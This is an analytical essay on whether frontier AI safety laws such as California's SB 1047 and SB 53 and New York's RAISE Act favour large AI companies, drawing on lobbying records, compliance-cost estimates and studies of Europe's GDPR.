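Three groups sponsored the bill. The most important was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, put the chance that AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years at 80 per cent, according to Understanding AI. The other two were Encode Justice, which organises young people on AI policy, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power. The latter's director welcomed the bill in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) as a check on Big Tech, which she said had put profits ahead of the public interest for decades.

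Meta wrote to Wiener in June, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes its complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports Y Combinator's claim that the bill could undermine competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters on 21 August, after the main amendments. Five days later, Elon Musk endorsed the bill in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), although his company xAI was training models large enough for the bill to affect.

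| Party | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Powerful models could cause catastrophes |
| Encode Justice | Sponsor | AI companies should meet the same standards as makers of other products |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Big Tech had put profits ahead of safety |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Frontier models affect national security, so the federal government should regulate them |
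| Google | Opposed | California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI |
| Meta | Opposed | The bill demanded compliance with standards that did not exist and would discourage open releases |
| Anthropic, July | Support only if amended | The state should not prescribe methods in such a young field |
| Anthropic, August | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Public safety plans and clearer liability would help prevent catastrophes at a feasible cost |
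| Elon Musk | Supported | AI is a potential risk to the public, like other products that governments regulate |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Startups could not afford compliance, and closed models would gain over open ones |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | Vague wording could hurt startups, open source and competition |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the strictest AI safety bill with a real chance of becoming law. If large developers wanted safety rules as protection from competitors, they should have liked the bill, which its critics said would cripple their rivals. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, called it funny that opponents had described it as a Trojan horse for the big AI companies when three of the biggest were against it. The blog also counts Anthropic as a supporter, but in its August letter, Anthropic (2024) said it was not certain of its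 judgment and listed provisions that still worried it.

Trade associations, the supposed proxies in the Heritage version, mostly sided with the large companies too. CCIA (2024), whose members include Google and Meta, belonged to a coalition that still opposed the bill after the August amendments, arguing that its impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, includes a quotation calling the bill an attack on open source and an attempt at regulatory capture. Chamber of Progress received money from large technology companies, so a group funded by supposed beneficiaries of capture was circulating the accusation.

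The sponsors' position also counts against the alliance claim, since they campaigned for a bill that most of the labs opposed. They kept supporting it after Anthropic obtained changes, which critics could see as deference to a lab, but the bill also changed in response to startups and open-source developers. Critics had better evidence in Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks co-founded that tests AI systems for safety and might have sold its services to developers covered by the bill. He gave up his stake that summer after opponents pointed out the conflict. His financial interest resembles that of Yandle's bootleggers more than anything the labs did, though he would have profited from compliance work and had no reason to want fewer AI companies.

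### Weaker rules and federal rules

A defender of the motive claim can reply that incumbents wanted a different kind of regulation. OpenAI's letter gives this reply some support. In it, OpenAI (2024) praised Biden's order and endorsed three bills in Congress, but argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It also said that federal agencies had expertise on biological and nuclear weapons that a state would struggle to hire.

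That last argument is reasonable. The claim about engineers leaving is weaker, because Wiener had said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing plans against biological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI said little in its letter about what the plans would require.

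The three federal bills that OpenAI endorsed would not have protected it from competitors, because a startup could have ignored all of them. One was the Senate bill on the AI Safety Institute, whose guidelines were voluntary. Another would have given researchers access to computing power, and the third would have funded AI education. Congress also seemed unlikely to pass anything stricter. Anthropic wrote in August that it doubted Congress would act in time, and gave this as a reason to accept a state law. In practice, preferring federal rules in 2024 meant having no binding rules for a while, which would have helped a company avoid costs but not keep out competitors.

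However, SB 1047 was a poor test of the claim that large labs wanted licensing to shut out competitors. A licence protects companies that have one from companies that don't. Liability offers no such protection, and it is a bigger threat to a company with many customers and a lot of money to lose. OpenAI could consistently have wanted the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 and opposed a bill that relied on lawsuits. Its opposition to SB 1047 refutes the idea that large labs welcomed safety rules in general, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Congress had seriously offered it licences.

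Anthropic's conduct is more open to interpretation. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have cost it relatively little, and it complained that some companies had no such policy. The final bill also required courts to consider whether a developer's plan was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models, which would have made careful labs' practices a benchmark for others. This might have given Anthropic an advantage over Meta or xAI, although both had far richer owners. Anthropic also asked the state to make the bill cover fewer developers, which a company planning to exclude competitors would be unlikely to do.

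Musk could gain even less from the bill in this way, because xAI was newer than its main rivals and would have had to meet the same requirements. Andreessen Horowitz was fighting the bill, supposedly on behalf of challengers, but Musk supported it, and the firm had invested in xAI that spring.

### Would large companies have stopped releasing their models?

SB 1047 could still have hurt an exempt startup that built its product on someone else's open-weight model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared Meta would close its models to avoid liability, leaving companies that could not afford to train their own without a model to build on. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford, told the publication that the bill "might protect the Big Tech".

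Timothy B. Lee explained in July how the bill could discourage Meta from releasing open models. Meta's largest Llama model was below the computation threshold, but its next one might not be. The July version of the bill would have made Meta responsible for both the original model and modified copies, including copies whose users had removed the safeguards. Lee compared this to making a truck manufacturer promise that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. He thought a court might let Meta argue that a model did more good than harm, for instance by helping companies find their own security flaws. But he expected cautious lawyers not to rely on that argument and to tell Meta to keep the weights private. He thought the market would then split into strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

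This argument is better than the claim that the bill covered startups directly. It doesn't depend on a conspiracy, and people with no closed model to protect shared the worry. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations committed to open software or open models, wrote on 8 August that they supported responsible development but that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. The AI Alliance, a coalition IBM and Meta launched, warned that the bill would make startups depend more on proprietary systems.

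Supporters pointed to the protections that Wiener had added. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), he argued that the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on duties for models outside the developer's control answered the open-source community's concerns. A company that spent that much on fine-tuning would have become responsible for the resulting model. The final wording on cheaper changes was odd because, read literally, it did not count a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as a derivative of the original model, which would have left out nearly all the copies Lee was worried about.

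I doubt Meta's lawyers were fully reassured, though, because the developer still had to test what people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, the developer could not publish the weights.

 

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this consequence, telling Lee that if the bill stopped a release, the developer should have been stopped. His answer is persuasive for a model that would really help somebody kill thousands of people, but less so for one that might contribute to one expensive cyberattack while also helping thousands of companies defend themselves.

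Falling costs would have limited the bill's damage to startups. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier of the time. But the coalition also complained that a competitor could train a similar model six months later, for less money, and escape regulation completely. If so, the bill would have delayed startups' access to an open model of a given strength by some months. DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its January 2025 release, far below the bill's threshold.

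Meta's willingness to release open models also depended on more than California law. In July 2025, months after SB 1047 failed, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The bill might have delayed or prevented a few of the strongest open releases, which would have helped companies selling closed models. That effect on competition would have been real but much smaller than the end of open-source AI.

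### Newsom's veto

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported a final Senate vote of 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. Several leading California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had opposed it, so the opposition was not only Republican.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

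In his veto message, Newsom first faulted the bill for leaving out small developers, whereas critics who alleged capture feared that the rules would reach them. He did not say that the bill would entrench incumbents. A law that met his objection by covering dangerous small models would be harder on startups than SB 1047. His complaint that the bill ignored whether AI was used in risky settings was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's preference for regulating use. Twelve days before the veto, he had also told a conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open source, so the message may not contain all his reasons.

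Newsom rejected two other arguments against the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. OpenAI got the veto it had asked for, but Newsom did not accept its argument that only Washington should regulate frontier models.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used its work in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York's legislature also passed a bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law.

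| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
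| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. SB 53's revenue threshold burdens newcomers less than SB 1047's cost threshold, because a startup can spend heavily on training before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product to sell, would have come under SB 1047 as soon as it trained a large enough model, but would have only the lighter duties under SB 53. This protects challengers but provides somewhat less safety, since a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has no customers.

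SB 53 covers more developers than SB 1047 in one respect. Its lighter duties apply regardless of training cost, so as computing gets cheaper, more small companies will pass 10²⁶ operations and have to publish basic information about their models. That is a minor burden compared with an audit, but a16z's earlier complaint about computation thresholds applies more to this part of SB 53 than to the final SB 1047.

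The labs were much friendlier to these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. AllMind, a news summary site, also lists Meta as a supporter and attributes the wider support to the bill's reliance on transparency and self-reporting instead of liability. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while calling for a federal law. Andreessen Horowitz's Collin McCune acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of startups, but said that regulating development risked entrenching the biggest companies.

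Large developers therefore opposed the strict bill and accepted the mild ones, whose main duties fell on them rather than on startups. This is easier to explain as an effort to keep their own costs down than as an effort to raise costs for small rivals. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million, but the amendments removed the ban and cut the fines.

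SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the largest developers published the frameworks it requires. The first prominent accusation of a violation came in February, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards promised in its own framework. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the disputed wording was ambiguous. The case exposed a weakness in the law, since a company can reduce its risk of violating its framework by promising less in it. The case also involved one of the richest companies in the industry, not a startup. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, which is too short a time to judge its effect on new competitors, and the RAISE Act is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

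## Whether safety rules favour large companies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not yet have a long enough record to show whether safety rules entrench incumbents, regardless of anyone's motives. For now, the claim that they do depends on economic reasoning, estimates of compliance costs and the effects of earlier laws.

People who make this claim often talk about AI laws in general. Thierer (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, told a House subcommittee that costly and contradictory rules would decimate "Little Tech". He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and liability threats. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that state legislators set out to constrain Big Tech but "built a moat around incumbents". It proposes protecting companies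 that carry out reasonable bias testing and impact assessments, so it seems to be mainly about discrimination laws. Laws on catastrophic risk impose different duties on far fewer companies, and can affect competition quite differently.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose that complying with a rule costs any company $2 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $10 million, which may lose its whole profit. Costs that grow with output don't favour large companies in this way. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites an estimate that quality-control rules add a premium of 23 per cent for concrete and 41 per cent for steel in nuclear plants. This makes nuclear power more expensive, but builders pay the premium on each tonne, so a large builder has no particular advantage.

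Writing a safety plan takes about as much work for a small AI developer as for a large one, while a more capable model takes longer to test. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated both kinds of cost under the strictest draft of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and compared them with the total investment needed to build a model, including chips.

| Training computation | Total investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
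|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, called these costs negligible. Its figures also show that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Investment rises about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but compliance costs less than double, so the burden relative to investment is 19 times as heavy for the smallest model. A rule can favour large companies in this sense and still cost too little to affect who enters the market.

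These estimates are rough. The Future Society assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, which probably overstates the cost for a European company. But it also assumed that developers buy their own chips, and compliance would be a larger share of the budget for a startup that rents them. It did not count the cost of a delayed release.

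If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the heavier duties in SB 53 do, the company with $10 million in the example pays nothing directly. For a growing company that reaches the limit, the same $2 million is 0.4 per cent of revenue. New York's law also exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Thierer's entrepreneur in a dorm room would almost certainly be in this group.

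### What compliance might cost

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has produced several of the recent American estimates. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about $100 an hour, the rate that California's economists have used for lawyers, the first year would cost between roughly $110,000 and $280,000. Even at $1,000 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $2.8 million, or less than 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million limit. The models also read an earlier, stricter version of the bill, which included outside audits.

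Asking language models to estimate compliance hours is a weak method, because they have no records of compliance with a law that nobody has yet had to follow. Rinehart used it because official estimates are often poor too. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), he looked at the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule under Biden's order. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. Three trade associations told it this was far too low. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart called all the estimates in the article "heroic", but even Claude's would come to about $115,000 of a lawyer's time at California's rate.

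The larger threat to small companies comes from laws that cover far more of them. California's economists estimated that new rules on automated decisions would cost a business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year, and that up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, examined AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions so broad that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Estimates from four language models ranged from $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. For a company with $10 million in annual revenue, that would be 2 to 6 per cent of revenue each year.

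Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, and he worries about the owner of a local coffee shop. That could be a good reason to simplify those rules, but it is irrelevant to a law for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

European figures are harder to use. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) says that a package of changes to several digital laws could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total covers companies of every kind and does not show what an AI developer pays. According to a Council of the EU document on the package, standards and guidance for the AI Act's high-risk rules were late, which threatened to raise compliance costs significantly. A small company may have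 to wait for them, while a large one can pay lawyers to predict what the rules will require.

Rinehart is sceptical of AI regulation and the Future Society wanted more of it, but both estimated the cost of frontier safety rules at around 1 per cent of a developer's revenue or investment, and usually far less. Their agreement is better evidence than either estimate alone, although neither had access to a company's accounts.

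### How an exempt company can still pay

A startup that buys access to a large developer's model may pay part of that developer's compliance costs. If a developer with $1 billion in revenue raised its prices to recover its full $2 million in compliance costs, a startup that spends $1 million a year on the model would pay an extra $2,000. The developer might not raise prices, because a fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Those companies could have passed their own compliance costs on to startups. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

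A company might also limit its growth to stay below a threshold. A company with revenue just under $500 million and a profit margin of 40 per cent would need another $5 million in sales to cover the $2 million compliance cost. That is growth of 1 per cent, so hardly any company would hold back. If the threshold were $10 million, a company just below it would have to grow by half to add the same $5 million in sales, and staying small would be tempting. An exemption therefore works best when the threshold is high compared with the cost of compliance. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

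Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the European Commission accepted that companies need a smoother transition as they outgrow the limits for small businesses. The Commission proposed extending some of small businesses' privileges under the AI Act, including relief on technical documentation, to companies with up to 750 people and €150 million in turnover, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*.

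A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time, as Ball warned. O'Keefe and Frazier note that training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million when people first proposed that threshold in 2023, so any company that reached it was well funded. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost $25 million in 2027 and about $6 million in 2031.

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 per cent a year, so developers need far fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. A startup may therefore be able to match last year's best model while staying below a threshold that model crossed, but it will probably cross the threshold if it tries to beat this year's leader. An old threshold thus burdens new challengers at the frontier more than it burdens imitators, who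 may pose many of the same risks.

Legislators have tried several ways to keep thresholds from becoming outdated. New York's original bill exempted developers that had spent less than $100 million on computing. In 2026 the state replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold that California uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly says the state's technology department may advise legislators to redefine who is covered, but legislators still have to act on that advice.

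SB 53 can also affect startups that adapt other companies' models. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the law counts the computation used for fine-tuning and other changes as well as for the initial training. JD Supra therefore advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to add up the computation. A startup that retrains a very large open-weight model may need a lawyer to find out whether it has become a frontier developer. If it has, it would face only the lighter duties, but the legal advice would still be a fixed cost.

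### The supply of open-weight models

Startups have more reason to worry about losing open-weight models than about slightly higher prices. A company that can download a model pays only to run and adapt it, and can keep using it whatever the developer does next. Without that option, it has to rent a model from a lab that may also be a competitor. Even startups that never use open weights can negotiate better terms with a lab, because the lab knows they could switch to an open model.

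The dispute over SB 1047 showed that a safety rule threatens the supply of open models if it requires developers to control a model after release. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change.

Disclosure rules are much easier for open-weight developers to follow. New York's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, and the developer can do this whether or not it publishes the weights. Reporting incidents is harder because the developer may never learn what people do with their copies, but a duty to report known incidents would not stop it from releasing the model.

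Europe offers some evidence on how developers respond. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes two tiers in the voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and those whose models pose a systemic risk have further duties on safety and security. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign the code in July 2025, while Google and OpenAI agreed to it, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

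That is weak evidence that the code favoured closed models. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, and it still had to obey the Act even without signing the code. Google and OpenAI also released open-weight models that summer, so the code evidently did not prevent them from doing so.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The most useful studies of how a technology law affects competition are about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been enforced since 25 May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation, wherever it is based, that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

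Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and a visitor's browser contacts those vendors when it loads the page. The researchers browsed each site as if from France and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors. The vendor market had also become 17 per cent more concentrated, because sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially Google and Facebook.

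By the end of 2018 both overall changes had disappeared. In advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, sites still used 6 per cent fewer vendors and the market was 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues could not say exactly why the rest recovered, because the use of vendors had been growing for years and they had no clean control group. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could ignore the law.

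The cause of this concentration is more relevant to AI than its size. Websites chose which vendors to keep, and they may have kept the large ones because they trusted them to comply or to provide a better service. A small vendor could have lost customers even if it had spent nothing on compliance. Similarly, a hospital might choose a large lab's model over a startup's because the lab publishes a safety framework, even if the law exempts the startup from publishing one.

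*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment deals in young European and American technology companies from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the monthly number of deals in Europe fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States after the regulation took effect, and by 30.3 per cent for ventures up to three years old. The effects were strongest in the first six months, and larger for companies that relied on data or sold to consumers.

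This design accounts for changes that affected investment on both sides of the Atlantic. But if some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other. The researchers found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which makes double counting less of a concern. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later found that established American investors also became less likely to lead funding rounds or invest alone after the GDPR, so European startups may have lost some experienced judgment as well as money.

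*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimates, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. It found that about a third of available apps left when the law took effect, and that the rate of new entry fell by 47.2 per cent. The paper models the market using a version of the fixed-cost argument. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue, *r*, exceeds its development cost, *C₀*. The GDPR raises that cost to *C₁* and, by limiting targeted advertising, reduces revenue by *Δ*, so the developer now needs *r − Δ > C₁*. An existing app survives if its remaining revenue covers the cost of making it comply, which is less than the cost of building a new one.

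Some of the missing apps would have succeeded, because developers can't tell in advance which ones people will like. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model to estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32 per cent.

According to a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Google probably caused the loss of a third of the Play Store's apps that had been blamed on the GDPR. Google was carrying out its first big purge of outdated and poor-quality apps at about the same time. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store, where developers had to follow the same law, had no comparable drop. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's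 revenue, so it is hard to see why the law would drive out so many apps.

The response is convincing about the total but does not show that the law had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. Google's purge cannot explain those answers, although developers who dislike a law may exaggerate its influence. The survey also missed anyone who had left the business. The GDPR probably reduced the number of apps, but by much less than a third.

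### How far the GDPR can stand in for an AI safety law

The GDPR is a good guide to laws on automated decisions, which also cover thousands of ordinary companies, but not to the direct effect of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In terms of the app model, a startup below the thresholds has the same development cost as before and loses no revenue, so nothing in the model would stop it from entering. Frontier safety laws also don't restrict how a developer earns money, whereas the GDPR restricted the data that many apps sold or used for advertising.

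The studies are more useful as evidence of indirect effects. Customers may prefer large suppliers when they are unsure about the law, and investors may avoid a whole sector for the same reason. Jia offered uncertainty about what counted as compliance as one explanation for the fall in investment. An investor in an AI startup has little reason to fear a $2 million cost that arrives when the company is earning $500 million, but may well worry that legislators will lower the limit or that nobody knows what a safety test has to show.

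### Forces that work against entrenchment

A rule that binds only the largest companies gives newcomers a small advantage. In the example with the $500 million limit, the incumbent pays $2 million and its challenger pays nothing. The advantage is too small to change the market, but critics of safety rules predict that it would go to the incumbent.

Shared standards can help small sellers too. A hospital that cannot test a model itself will probably rely on the developer's reputation, which favours famous companies. If an unknown startup could show that it had passed a respected test, the hospital would have less reason to insist on one. Ball has proposed such a system, in which private bodies certify developers voluntarily and the developers gain some protection from lawsuits. It would help small sellers only if they could afford the certificate, which Perault of Andreessen Horowitz doubted.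 None of the GDPR studies tested this mechanism, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on whether to regulate AI, suggest that a law could take effect only once AI tools can do most of the required work below a set cost. That would reduce the advantage of a large legal department. They accept that some costs would remain, and a startup might have to buy the tools from the labs it competes with.

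The cost of computation limits competition far more than any of the safety rules considered in 2024 would have, and Amodei said it concentrates power with or without regulation. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations requires an investment of almost €2 billion, 97 per cent of it for chips and other hardware, and that compliance adds €1.4 million. In late 2023, before any developer had to follow the AI Act, it counted only six companies with a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, though hardware has become cheaper since.

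Delay is the main exception. If investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, each month that a finished €2 billion project can't be sold costs about €17 million, twelve times the estimated cost of compliance. An incumbent can keep selling its existing models while it waits for approval, but a startup with a single model has nothing else to sell. A rule that requires permission before release could therefore seriously harm a challenger even if the application were free.

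### Which designs favour large companies

How much a safety rule favours large companies depends on whom it covers and what it requires them to do.

| Design | Examples | Does it favour large companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Costly duties for companies of almost any size | GDPR, AB 1018 | Yes, because small companies pay a much larger share of their revenue |
| Permission before release | Altman's 2023 licences | Yes at the frontier, mainly because of delay |
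| Control of a model after release | Early versions of SB 1047 | Yes, if it stops open-weight releases that startups depend on |
| A fixed computation threshold alone | Biden's order, the EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier | Little at first, but more as computing gets cheaper |
| Computation and training cost | The final SB 1047 | Little directly, though it could burden a startup that spends heavily before it has sales |
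| Computation and revenue, with mostly disclosure duties | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act | No, apart from small indirect costs |

Companies would still face fixed costs if new harms were left to general law, as Dickinson prefers, because they would have to defend lawsuits. A company with $10 million in revenue that spends $2 million on its defence loses 20 per cent of its revenue, the same share as it would under a badly designed safety rule.

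A crude threshold matters less when the duty it triggers is light, as with the reports required by Biden's order. The European Act imposes heavier safety and security duties on developers of systemic-risk models, whatever their revenue, so it is more likely than SB 53 to burden a small challenger. Even so, the Future Society estimated that complying with a stricter draft would cost only 0.42 per cent of the investment in a model at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

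## What labs, investors and safety groups lobbied for

Most of the evidence on motive shows companies asking for weaker rules. Anthropic has been the main exception since 2025, and it is also the lab with the closest ties to safety groups. The text of a rule can show whether it favours large companies, but testing the claim about motive requires evidence of what companies requested, preferably in private. Testing the claim about an alliance requires evidence of whom they worked with.

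### What policy experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is the most direct academic study. It is based on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to achieve it.

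Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. A think tank executive said AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, so they were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. An economist said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

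A former congressional staffer came closest to supporting the claim about motive. The staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, because their own costs would barely rise while competitors had to catch up. Anthropic might have gained an advantage from SB 1047 in this way, though mainly over other large developers.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Thirteen named ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten named influence over academic research. Nine said companies withheld or selected information. Seven mentioned the news media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to executives' technical or social standing.

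The experts said companies told officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, that open source drives economic growth, and that government should regulate uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. Critics of safety rules also made these arguments in 2024. One of the study's clearest examples of attempted capture involved a startup trying to weaken a rule. Two experts independently brought up Mistral, a French startup in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act.

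The study records experts' worries and does not measure what companies achieved. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured yet. The researchers found some of the experts through people they knew, and Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had reportedly helped draft Biden's order.

That April, Will Henshall reported in Time magazine that companies that supported regulation in public were often less supportive in closed meetings with congressional offices, where they tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules. His sources had attended such meetings or knew about them. One congressional staffer told him that technology companies push back whenever anyone tries to make something mandatory.

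Anonymous staffers who want stricter laws may exaggerate companies' resistance. But a lab that wanted compulsory rules to keep out competitors would have had good reason to ask for them in those meetings, and Henshall's sources described the opposite. His report supports the charge that labs were insincere about regulation, but it contradicts the theory that they secretly wanted a lot of it.

### Safety as an argument against binding rules

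Some researchers think labs use safety work to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this could work with evaluations, the tests labs run for dangerous abilities. A lab tells officials that its tests are rigorous enough for them to rely on its voluntary promises, but also that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws, so government should fund more research first. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in a 2023 consultation, and Anthropic used the same idea in 2024 to argue against prescriptive legislation in California.

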